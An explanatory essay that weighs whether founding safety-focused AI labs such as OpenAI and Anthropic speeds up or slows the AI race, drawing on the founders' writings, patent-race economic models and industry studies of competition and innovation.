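# Does a safety-focused entrant speed up or slow down a technology race?

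## What is the case for founding a safety-focused AI company?

A safety-focused AI company develops advanced artificial intelligence but says its purpose is to make the technology less dangerous, and that it will give up some speed or profit to do so. The two main examples are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both have since become frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

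People who fear a technology usually avoid it or campaign against it. The founders of safety-focused AI companies thought that staying away would only leave the work to others, and that they could do more good by building the technology themselves. Their critics think that another company in the race makes everyone hurry. Economists have long debated a similar question in ordinary industries, where they call a firm that newly joins a market or race an entrant and the firms already there incumbents. A safety-focused entrant is unusual because its founders want the race they are joining to be run more carefully.

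### The argument in four premises

Founders tend to give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any single company does.
2. If a careful company does not take a place at the frontier, a less careful one will.
3. A company at the frontier can influence how the other companies build.
4. The careful company adds little to the pace, that is, to how fast the best available capability improves.

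If all four premises hold, the world is safer with the company than without it. The conclusion can still be true if one of them is false. A company with no influence over its rivals could do some good by taking the place of a reckless firm, and a company with great influence could do good even if no other firm would have taken its place. The claim about pace is harder to do without, because a company that speeds everyone up needs to provide a large benefit elsewhere to make up for it.

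### What OpenAI's founders wrote

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." He argued that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would receive start-up-like pay. The project would also strongly support regulation. Musk replied the same evening that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Altman's email is part of the court record in Musk's lawsuit against him, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

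In the email, Altman assumes that AI is coming and that Google would otherwise get there first. He doesn't argue that Google would be careless. He seems to have worried at least as much about who would hold the technology as about how they would build it. A follow-up a month later, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, supports this reading. The aim was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", in a distributed future that Altman thought the safest. Musk has since given a more personal account. Testifying in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he traced OpenAI back to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". Musk was testifying as a party to a lawsuit eleven years after the event, so the emails are the better guide to what the founders were thinking.

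In its December launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described the need for a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. Open publication fits the aim of keeping AI out of one company's hands, but it fits less well with any aim of slowing development, since rivals can read the papers too.

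OpenAI's early leaders thought that being a leading lab required speed and much more computing power. In February 2016, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was becoming more likely to succeed each year and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, listed what the business of building safe AGI required. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The first item was "Have the best AI results each year", and another was to go from 600 to 5,000 of the specialized chips that train AI models as soon as possible. OpenAI (2024) released these messages itself during its dispute with Musk.

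By 2018 this had become official policy. OpenAI's Charter stated the premise about influence plainly, saying that the organization had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter also expressed concern about a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. It pledged that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which has replaced this language for practical purposes, is vaguer. In it, Altman makes no pledge to stop competing, but does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further.

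### What Anthropic's founders wrote

Anthropic's founders put more weight on research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods fail on small models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example of debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He and others had written about debate at OpenAI in 2018, but for years the models could not argue coherently enough for a human to judge them. In the same interview, Amodei said that part of the plan was "to make other organizations more like us".

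The influence premise has two parts. A frontier lab may learn things about safety that nobody could learn elsewhere, and it may show rivals how to behave. Someone could accept either part and doubt the other. The two also have different requirements, because a researcher needs a model good enough to study, but not necessarily the best in the world.

*Core views* acknowledges that this creates a trade-off. Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology through research meant to make it safe, but also avoid falling so far behind that its research became useless. It described two precautions. It mostly kept its capabilities research (work that makes models generally better) unpublished, to avoid advancing the field. And after training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it prioritized safety research over a public release, and began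 deploying Claude only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. These precautions suggest that the founders cared about pace, but they don't show how much Anthropic added to it, because a company can hurry its rivals without publishing anything, for instance by competing for the same staff or customers. In *Anthropic*, a page of personal notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complains that it doesn't discuss the incentives pushing Anthropic's founders, funders and staff to accelerate, or how the company's actions would affect other labs.

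*Core views* only implies that AI is coming anyway. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states it openly. It calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off when some of the leading labs care about safety than when the field is left to companies that care less. This passage contains the first two premises and hints at the third, but omits the fourth.

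*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restates Anthropic's founding idea, that a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. The main mechanism is what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which a successful company with good safety practices leads its rivals to adopt them. Amodei writes that this works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", a concession from the person with perhaps the strongest interest in denying it. Amodei still judges that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but does not estimate how large the acceleration was. On the podcast three years earlier, Amodei had already described the trade-offs of being at the frontier as "net positive", but with "a lot in both directions".

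The concession shows that the premises about influence and pace are in tension. A lab that trails far behind adds little to the pace but gives its rivals little reason to copy it, while a leading lab has its rivals' attention but also makes them try to catch up. For both premises to hold, a founder needs a position where the lab's influence is already large and its effect on the pace is still small. Amodei's essay leaves room for such a position in a footnote, which says that the race to the top also works to some extent for companies that are not leading, just less powerfully. The important open question is how much weaker the effect is for those companies.

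### Coming anyway, but when?

The premise that someone will build AI regardless can mean two things. The weaker reading, which Altman's 2015 email supports, is that nobody can prevent AI permanently. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the stronger claim that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Only the stronger claim is about timing, and people can still have some say over whether a technology takes five years or fifteen even when it is certain to arrive. That difference could matter a lot for the safety of the people living through it.

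Amodei's view of the date shifted during 2026. The January essay called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", allowing only for a slight moderation. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, through a plan that depended partly on coordination between companies and between governments. The two views are compatible, since a single company may be unable to move a date that all of them could move together. But the shift weakens the founding argument a little, because none of the four premises covers a new company's effect on coordination. If coordination is possible, a new company might make it more likely by being willing to take part, or less likely by adding another party that has to agree.

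### Three outcomes

Whether a safety-focused company makes things better depends on three outcomes, and it could improve one without improving the others. They are the arrival date (how soon the dangerous capability exists), care (how much effort the builders put into making it safe), and who leads when it arrives.

The same act by an entrant can make rivals more careful and also speed up the race. If a careful newcomer releases an excellent model with a thorough report on its dangers, rivals may start writing such reports, but they may also rush their next models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers the AI industry, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing induces others to race both toward superintelligence and toward the "top" in safety practices. He thinks this top is still badly inadequate, which makes running both races a poor trade, and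 he notes that by Amodei's own account a company can raise others' standards from second place. A reader who thinks Anthropic's practices are close to sufficient could accept Mowshowitz's description and still conclude that running both races is worthwhile.

It is also unclear whether a new entrant speeds up or slows down AI development. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asks what to expect when an AI lab splits in two, as OpenAI in effect did. The two halves now compete, so they may rush and neglect safety. But the split may also make the same people less productive in total, and may end the open sharing of research sooner, which slows everyone else. The post also suggests that rivalry helps straightforward engineering more than it helps lucky discoveries. Competition would then speed up development if progress depends mainly on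 making models bigger, but perhaps not if it depends on a new idea.

Replacing the leader of the race is an improvement only if the new leader is better and stays that way, and the OpenAI emails show how quickly that can come into doubt. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they all feared from DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They wrote because they feared the structure Musk wanted would let him become the dictator instead.

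### Compared with what?

If a safety-focused company had not entered the race, at least three other things might have happened. The founders might have worked in universities or in policy, with no extra company in the race. A less careful company might have taken the same place. Or the founders might have stayed at an incumbent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. In this example, the number of safety researchers in the whole industry stands for care, and multiplying it by the years before the technology arrives gives the total amount of safety work.

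| What happens | Years until arrival | Safety researchers | Researcher-years | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful newcomer exists | 9 | 100 | 900 | The newcomer |
| No extra company | 10 | 80 | 800 | An incumbent |
| A less careful company in its place | 9 | 70 | 630 | The less careful company |
| The same people stay at an incumbent | 10 | 110 | 1,100 | That incumbent |

The same newcomer can look good or bad depending on what would have happened without it. Compared with a world with no extra company, it leaves a year less time but adds 100 researcher-years, a mixed result. Compared with a less careful company, it leaves the same amount of time and adds 270 researcher-years, which looks like a clear success. But if its founders could have persuaded their old employer to hire more safety staff, founding the newcomer left a year less time and 200 fewer researcher-years.

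The case for founding the company also depends on the premise about pace. Compared with having no extra company, the newcomer increases total safety work only if it brings the technology's arrival forward by less than two years. If the technology arrived in eight years, the newcomer's 100 researchers would complete 800 researcher-years of work, the same total as the world would have had without it.

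Researcher-years are a crude measure because they count an early year the same as a late one. Amodei's September essay argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have been nearly useless for studying the risks of AI agents, like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas an extra year or two just before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If so, an entrant that sped up the early years did less harm than the table implies. Amodei founded a company in 2021 and so has an interest in this view, though it could still be right. But early speed may also do harm later, by bringing in money and rivals that make the late years faster too.

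For Anthropic the comparison with staying put is a real one. Its founders were already at an incumbent, and *Core views* notes that members of the founding team had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. What they could have achieved by staying depends on how much say they had, and their accounts of leaving differ in emphasis:

- Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).
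- In an interview that Business Today (2026) quotes, Amodei asked why one should argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".
- Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and co-founder, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the group was "running towards something versus running away from something".
- Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the group had already been making its bet on scale and safety inside OpenAI, and came to want an organization devoted to it from top to bottom.

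Staying would probably have achieved little if trust had broken down. But if the group was already free to pursue its plan, it gave up a position inside the leading lab and created a second competitor by leaving. The accounts are consistent with either possibility, and all of them come from the people who left.

### What evidence could test each premise

Nobody can rerun the last decade without OpenAI or Anthropic, so every test of the case is indirect, and each kind of evidence bears on only some of its premises.

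The claim that someone will build AI regardless is easiest to check in its stronger form, by looking at how quickly rivals match each advance and whether they continue when one lab holds back. Whether a less careful company would have taken the safety-focused company's place is a question of replaceability, the idea that if another person or company would have stepped in, only the difference between the two counts. Evidence on this includes who else had the money and staff, and how often several scientists have made the same discovery at about the same time.

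Comparing rivals' safety practices before and after the newcomer adopted its own can help test whether it influenced them, though they may have been responding to governments or customers. Research on whether competition makes developers cut corners is also relevant, because that pressure could cancel out any good the newcomer's example does.

There is more evidence on how a new company affects the pace of the race than on any other part of the case. It includes mathematical models of races, studies of how incumbents react when a new firm arrives, and the release dates of the AI companies themselves. Most of the models and industry studies compare a market with a given number of firms to the same market with one more. The founders rest much of their case on a different comparison, between their company and a less careful firm in the same place, which most of this work doesn't address.

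## In theory, does one more competitor make a race faster?

In the standard economic model of a research race, several firms look for the same discovery and the first to make it takes the whole prize. Economists developed the model around 1980 with patents in mind. It covers when the discovery arrives and which firm leads, but not how careful each firm is, so a careful firm and a reckless one with the same budget are interchangeable.

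### The standard race

Firm i chooses how much to spend per year, xᵢ. Its spending determines its hazard rate, h(xᵢ), which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. Spending more raises the hazard rate, but with diminishing returns. The firms' hazard rates add up to H, the hazard rate of the race as a whole. The expected wait for the discovery is 1/H, and firm i's chance of making it first is its share of the total, h(xᵢ)/H.

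The firm's expected payoff follows in three steps:

1. The chance that the race is still running after t years is e^(−Ht). A dollar received at that point is worth e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate.
2. While the race runs, firm i has a chance h(xᵢ) per year of winning the prize V, and it pays xᵢ per year. On average it gains h(xᵢ)V − xᵢ per year.
3. Adding up these gains over all future dates, with the weights from step 1, gives an expected payoff of (h(xᵢ)V − xᵢ)/(r + H).

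This formula depends on rivals only through H, their combined speed, so a firm doesn't need to know who its rivals are or what they want.

The formula also determines how much a firm spends. A firm that wins today gains the prize, V, but gives up the payoff it expected from continuing the race. So it raises its spending until h′(xᵢ) × (V − payoff) = 1, where h′(xᵢ) is the extra hazard rate that the last dollar buys. A firm therefore spends more now if its expected payoff from continuing falls.

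The model leaves out experience. A firm's past spending has no effect on its current chance of success, which is also true of the economist Jennifer Reinganum's race models, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. A firm that joined yesterday is as likely to win tomorrow as a ten-year-old firm with the same budget. This probably exaggerates what a newcomer adds at first, since real newcomers need time to catch up. It also rules out preemption, in which a firm uses its lead to keep a rival out.

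### What a fourth firm does

Suppose three firms each have a hazard rate of 10% a year. Their combined rate is 30%, so the expected wait is 3.3 years. The table shows what happens if a fourth firm joins or if one of the three splits in two.

| What happens | Total hazard rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms at 10% | 30% | 3.3 years |
| A fourth joins at 10% and the others don't react | 40% | 2.5 years |
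| A fourth joins at 10% and the others rise to 12% | 46% | 2.2 years |
| One of the three splits into two teams at 5% | 30% | 3.3 years |
| Both teams have rehired to 10% | 40% | 2.5 years |

In the third row, the newcomer's own work shortens the expected wait by about ten months, and the reaction of the other three shortens it by another four. The effect is smaller when the race is already crowded. If ten firms at 10% were racing, the expected wait would be one year, and an eleventh would shorten it by only about a month.

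The split resembles Anthropic's founders leaving OpenAI. With these numbers, it doesn't change the pace at first, and then has the same effect as a new firm once both halves have grown back to full size. But the 5% figure assumes that half of the people make half of the progress, which conflicts with the model's assumption of diminishing returns. If a firm has to quadruple its budget to double its hazard rate, each half-sized team has a hazard rate of 7.1%, and the split immediately shortens the wait to 2.9 years. Losing shared tools and colleagues would slow the teams down. In some markets, dividing the work differently changes nothing, as the title of Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* suggests.

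The two classic papers disagree about whether existing firms speed up when a fourth arrives, because they make different assumptions about when firms pay. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm commits its whole research budget at the start. A new rival makes this money less likely to pay off, so each firm commits less. The discovery still comes sooner, provided that when one firm does a little more research, its rivals don't cut theirs by as much as it added.

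Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, had firms pay a fixed cost to join and then a running cost until one of them wins. The payoff formula comes from this version. Here a new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but also shortens the time it has to keep paying. The rival makes a continuing race less attractive, so each firm spends more. The discovery comes sooner because there are more firms and each is spending more.

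Despite this disagreement, a new firm speeds up the race in both models. Take the same three firms, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, a discount rate of 5% and the rule that quadrupling the budget doubles the hazard rate. When a fourth identical firm joins, each firm's hazard rate falls to 9.2% with Loury's costs and rises to 10.5% with Lee and Wilde's. The expected wait falls from 3.3 years to 2.7 with Loury's costs and to 2.4 with Lee and Wilde's. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for much of a data centre before training anything in it and pay salaries for as long as the work goes on. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a new AI company would make each of its rivals work harder, but the race as a whole speeds up either way.

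Loury also found that too many firms join the race and that they run it too fast, even if the discovery is perfectly safe. Lee and Wilde didn't dispute either finding. Each firm ignores the fact that its spending reduces the others' chances, so together they pay for a lot of duplicated work. A firm that cared about society would therefore have a reason to go slower than its rivals.

### An entrant with a different aim

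Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, modeled a winner-take-all race between two for-profit firms, then replaced one of them with a public firm that maximizes social welfare. Both firms then invest less than the two for-profit firms did, the discovery comes later, and welfare is higher.

*Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D* (Naseem, 2002) sets out the payoffs behind this result. The public firm does not care which firm wins, and it counts both firms' costs as its own. A for-profit firm that wins gains a prize its rival would otherwise have had. The public firm sees no gain in that transfer, so its spending is worthwhile only to the extent that it brings the discovery forward. In the spending condition, the public firm subtracts both firms' combined payoff from V, while a for-profit firm subtracts only its own. The public firm therefore has less to gain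 from finishing the race, so it spends less. Its rival then faces a slower opponent, and in a race with running costs, the rival spends less too.

The public firm in this result replaces a competitor, while a newly founded AI company would add one, so the result doesn't directly support founding a careful AI company. The next table compares the two cases under the assumptions of the earlier example, including Lee and Wilde's running costs.

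| Who is in the race | Hazard rates | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two for-profit firms | 9.1% each | 5.5 years |
| One for-profit firm and one public firm | 8.6% and 5.9% | 6.9 years |
| Two for-profit firms and one public firm | 9.7% each and 5.7% | 4.0 years |
| Three for-profit firms | 10% each | 3.3 years |

Replacing a rival with the public firm delays the discovery by about a year and a half. Adding the public firm to the two rivals brings the discovery forward by about the same amount, even though the public firm is the slowest of the three. Its entry also makes the two rivals work a little harder. A founder who cites the slowing effect is therefore assuming that a less careful company would otherwise have taken their company's place.

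The public firm also has different goals from a safety-focused entrant. It treats an early discovery as purely good and limits its spending only to avoid waste. A firm that feared the technology would spend even less, and one that cared only about delay would spend nothing, which amounts to staying out of the race. In this model, therefore, the only reason for a founder worried about the technology to join is to change who wins.

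Caring about who wins makes a firm race harder. Suppose the entrant values its own victory at V and a rival's victory at zero, and ignores its rivals' costs. Its spending condition is then the same as a for-profit firm's. If it thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster, it has more to lose while the race continues, so it will outspend a for-profit firm in the same position. OpenAI's founders, who feared a DeepMind victory and called for urgency, fit this pattern. A safety-focused entrant can therefore be slower or faster than an ordinary competitor, depending on whether it worries more about when the technology arrives or about who builds it first.

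The result also changes when a losing firm can copy the winner. Naseem adds a parameter for the share of the prize that the for-profit firm can still collect after losing to the public one. The model is the same as Delbono and Denicolò's when that share is zero, and the same as a 1998 model by Joanna Poyago-Theotoky when it is one. In Poyago-Theotoky's model, the for-profit firm leaves much of the research to the public firm and copies the result, so the public firm invests more than its rival. In Naseem's numerical example, the for-profit firm responds to public research by cutting its own only if it can collect more than 89% of the prize by copying. Below that threshold, it still treats the public firm mainly as a competitor.

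*Public regulation of R&D racings*, a preliminary draft by Bontems and Vercammen (2006), likewise finds that a public firm invests especially aggressively when much of the benefit of its research spills over to others. Such a firm speeds up because it counts benefits that a for-profit firm could not charge for. A safety-focused lab that believed its models would cure diseases might speed up for the same reason.

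*R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006) is the usual counterexample to the idea that a public firm slows a race. *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D* (Basak and Wang, 2019) describes it as a patent race in which the public firm spends more on research than is best for society. Bontems and Vercammen, however, list it among papers in which a public firm slows the race and raises welfare. Both descriptions could be right, because a firm can spend more than is best for society and still spend less than the for-profit firm it replaced. If Basak and Wang are right, an entrant can sincerely aim at everyone's welfare and still go too fast.

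### When anyone can join

All of these results assume a fixed number of for-profit firms. But a new firm may discourage others from joining, and under free entry this can cancel its entire effect on the race's pace.

Suppose that joining the race costs K, and that firms keep joining until one more could not expect to recover this cost. The last firm in then just breaks even:

(h(x)V − x)/(r + H) = K

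Its payoff is K, so its spending condition becomes h′(x) × (V − K) = 1, which determines x from the prize and the cost of joining alone. Rearranging the break-even equation gives the speed of the whole race:

H = (h(x)V − x)/K − r

Every term on the right-hand side describes the prize, the discount rate or the last firm to join, so a careful firm elsewhere in the race can't change H, whether it works quickly, slowly or not at all.

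Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, prove this for a class of situations, including the research race, in which each firm's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum of all firms' actions. They assume that at least one of the firms that just break even is in the race both before and after the change. The number of break-even firms adjusts, leaving the sum of all firms' actions the same.

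For example, suppose thirty small firms, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year, just break even when the total is 30%. A careful company then announces it will enter at 5%. If all thirty small firms still joined, the total would be 35% and each would lose money, so five stay out and the total returns to 30%. If the careful company later cancels its plans, five small firms take its place. The expected wait is 3.3 years whether or not the careful company enters.

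Under free entry, the careful company adds nothing to the speed of the race, exactly as its founders assumed. It also has a one-in-six chance of making the discovery itself, a chance that would otherwise have gone to firms that may care less about safety. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about pollution. If firms differ in how much they pollute, people are better off when cleaner firms produce a larger share of the same total output. A company that can commit to its research budget before others decide whether to join could have an even better chance of making the discovery. *Innovation by leaders* (Etro, 2004) finds that an incumbent in that position has more incentive to invest than any outsider.

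By the same logic, a careful company can't delay the race by slowing down, because new firms join until the total rate of innovation is back where it was. An agreement among some of the firms fails for the same reason. Anderson and colleagues apply their result to research cooperation, which Erkal and Piccinin (2010) had studied in *Cooperative R&D under uncertainty with free entry*, and conclude that cooperation between some firms leaves the total rate unchanged. A founder who uses free entry to excuse the company's own speed therefore can't expect a pause by the company to delay anything.

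Whether frontier AI comes close to free entry is an empirical question, but the theory shows when the result would fail. One case is when no other company was about to join, so the careful company displaces nobody and adds its full hazard rate to the race. Large entry costs make this more likely. Polo, in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, notes that economies of scale and the size of the market limit how many firms can survive. If that limit is three or four, the number of firms can't adjust smoothly as it does in the thirty-firm example.

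In the earlier example with running costs, each of three for-profit firms expects a payoff worth 16.7% of the prize before the cost of joining. With four firms, each expects 12.6%. If joining costs 15% of the prize, three firms join and a fourth stays out. Suppose a careful company joins anyway, because its backers will accept a loss, and competes like the others. The three incumbents have already paid to join and gain nothing by leaving, so the total rises to 42% and the wait falls from 3.3 years to 2.4. Donors and investors who support a company for its mission can therefore make it speed up the race more than an ordinary start-up would, because the start-up would not have entered.

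The result also weakens if some firms can join more cheaply than others. Anderson and colleagues show that in this case, when one firm becomes more aggressive, total effort rises even though fewer firms take part. The firms with the highest entry costs drop out first, and those that remain can still break even in a faster race. The careful company's effort is therefore only partly offset.

The most direct way an extra company could slow a race is to hire scarce researchers away from its rivals and assign some of them to safety work. Suppose that only a fixed number of people can do the research, and that the careful company hires enough of them to cut its rivals' combined hazard rate by 10 percentage points. If it assigns half of them to safety work that does not advance capabilities, and the other half are as productive as before, the total hazard rate falls from 30% to 25% and the wait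 grows from 3.3 years to 4.0. But this requires talent to stay scarce. If bidding for researchers raises pay, more people will train for the field, and some will go to the rivals.

Knowledge spillovers have the opposite effect, because they change other firms' costs and the prize they expect. A newcomer that publishes its methods can lower K, the cost of joining in the formula for H, for the firms that follow. Suppose K is one sixth of the prize, which gives a total of 30% in the running example, and allow fractional numbers of firms. If the newcomer's papers cut the cost of joining by a tenth, the wait falls from 3.3 years to 2.9. If its success instead convinces others that the prize is a tenth larger than they thought, the wait falls to 2.7. The newcomer could cause either change without being one of the faster firms in the race.

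## Do markets with more firms innovate faster?

In most of the race models, an extra firm makes the discovery happen sooner. But firms in real industries already sell products, so a new rival affects their current profits as well as the prize they hope to win. A firm's next product can also cannibalize, or take sales from, its last one. Some economists have looked for a general pattern by comparing many industries, and others have modeled single industries in detail.

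### Why competition spurs some firms and discourages others

The best-known result comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), who found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation follows an inverted U. It rises as an industry becomes more competitive, peaks and then falls. Economists call this the competition-innovation curve.

In their explanation, a firm's gain from innovating is its profit afterwards minus its profit now. When two firms have equally good technology, more price competition lowers what both earn now, so each has more to gain by getting ahead and escaping that competition. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, and its reward for catching up is the profit of a firm with an equal rival. More competition shrinks that reward, so the firm tries less hard to catch up.

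In the model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A leader earns π a year and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms each earn a share ε of π, which is one half if they collude fully and zero in a price war. A firm can buy a chance n per year of moving up a step, at a cost of n²/2, and a laggard has an extra chance h of catching up by copying. The leader doesn't invest, because if it moved ahead again the laggard would automatically learn its previous technology. If firms don't discount the future, they choose these rates:

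- each level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2(1 − ε)π) − h
- the laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

More competition (a lower ε) makes level firms innovate faster (a higher n₀), which in turn makes laggards innovate more slowly (a lower n₋₁). Which effect is larger depends on how many industries are level, and this also depends on competition. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to break away, so industries stay level for a long time and a bit more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, level firms soon break away and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries are uneven and more competition mainly discourages laggards.

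The next table works through an example with π = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of a leader's | Level firm's rate | Laggard's rate, without copying | Time the industry is level | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (price war) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

From the top row to the bottom, level firms raise their effort by more than half and laggards cut theirs by more than a third, but total innovation changes by only about 2%. Half of these innovations are laggards catching up and half move the frontier, so the frontier's pace follows the same inverted U as the total.

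Every industry in the model has exactly two firms, however hard they compete. To apply the curve to a new AI company, one has to assume that an extra firm makes the others compete harder.

### The British data and the dispute about them

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange, using data from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins. An industry whose firms make no profit after the cost of capital scores 1, and one whose profits average 10% of sales scores 0.9. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

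The curve peaks at about 0.95, close to the median, so there are industries on both sides of the peak. By the fitted equation, an industry with profits of 10% of sales patents 36% less than one at the peak, and an industry with no profits patents 44% less. These differences are much bigger than those in the example above.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since a successful innovator may drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that affected competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market, and still found the inverted U. As their theory also predicted, firms in more competitive industries were further apart in technology, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closer together.

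Researchers who turned to American data have found almost every possible shape:

- Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological advance in more competitive manufacturing industries, whether they used patents or productivity growth as the measure.
- Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation falls slightly as competition increases.
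- Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found the inverted U again, with several measures of innovation.

Hashmi's result is especially fragile. An earlier draft (Hashmi 2011) found that more competition goes with more innovation, the opposite of the published finding. To separate cause from effect, the draft used several measures of foreign competition, and the published paper used industry exchange rates instead. The draft also found American firms to be closer to each other in technology than British firms, while the published paper found the reverse. In the draft's data, American industries averaged 0.76 on the competition scale and British ones 0.95, so the location of the British peak is weak evidence about American firms.

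The original British result is also disputed. In a 2011 reanalysis, *Innovation and competition: An unstable relationship*, Juan Correa concluded that the inverted U does not hold, according to *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

The statistician Andrew Gelman came to a more favorable view in 2025, after Aghion and a co-author had won the Nobel prize in economics. Aghion and colleagues had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn downward somewhere even if innovation only levels off. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, used two straight lines with a smooth bend between them, which can level off without falling. The estimated probability of a rise followed by a fall was still above 99%. But Gelman warns that this result is sensitive to his assumption that all 17 industries share one curve. In a longer blog post, *Reanalysis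 of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he also doubts that patents are a good measure of innovation, and is baffled that the furniture industry has so many.

The inverted U is probably a real pattern in this British dataset, but it is a poor guide to any single industry. Studies that model one industry's buyers, prices and costs give a better idea of how one more firm affects a particular technology.

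### Processors with and without AMD

For years Intel and a smaller rival, AMD, made nearly all the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, fitted a model of the two companies and their customers to data from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry without AMD. They measured innovation by processor speed on standard tests, which is closer to how people measure progress in AI than patents are.

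Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimate that processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Ten years of progress would have taken about five months less. Consumers would still have been $12 billion a year worse off because Intel would have charged much higher prices.

The reason is that processors don't wear out, so a company that has sold one to everybody has to compete with its own old products. In 2004, 82% of personal computer purchases were replacements. Without AMD, Intel would still have needed better processors to persuade people to upgrade, and it could have charged them more for each improvement. Competition from AMD forced prices down, so each improvement earned less and both companies invested less.

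| Who is in the market | Quality steps per quarter | Research spending per quarter | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million | $194 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million | $297 |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 0.501 | $652 million | $147 |

Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together, but innovated only 4.2% faster. In this industry, large changes in research spending made little difference to the pace of innovation.

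In the processor model, two Intels innovate 20% more slowly than one because their price war leaves too little profit from each improvement. This conflicts with Aghion and colleagues' explanation of the inverted U, in which firms with equal technology innovate hard to escape each other. Goettler and Gordon attribute the differences between their results and the earlier model's to durable products and to leaders that keep investing.

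Goettler and Gordon's result depends on their assumptions about buyers and pricing. In their model, if many more people were buying a processor for the first time, Intel would depend less on upgrades and would innovate more slowly without AMD than with it. Competition also speeds up innovation if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. When the firms set prices without considering future upgrades, innovation was about 2% faster with both companies than with Intel alone.

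Most AI customers rent access to a model by the month or pay for what they use, so a new model doesn't compete with an old one they already own, as a new processor does. Many are also first-time customers. Both differences weaken the reason for expecting a monopolist to innovate faster, so it would be a mistake to cite AMD as evidence that a second AI lab slows down the first.

### The plateau in hard disk drives

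The processor study compares one firm with two, but OpenAI and Anthropic joined a field that may already have had several. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied the hard disk drive industry, which consolidated from about a dozen firms to three between 1996 and 2016. They built a model in which firms can improve their technology, buy a rival or leave the market, and estimated it from what the firms had done.

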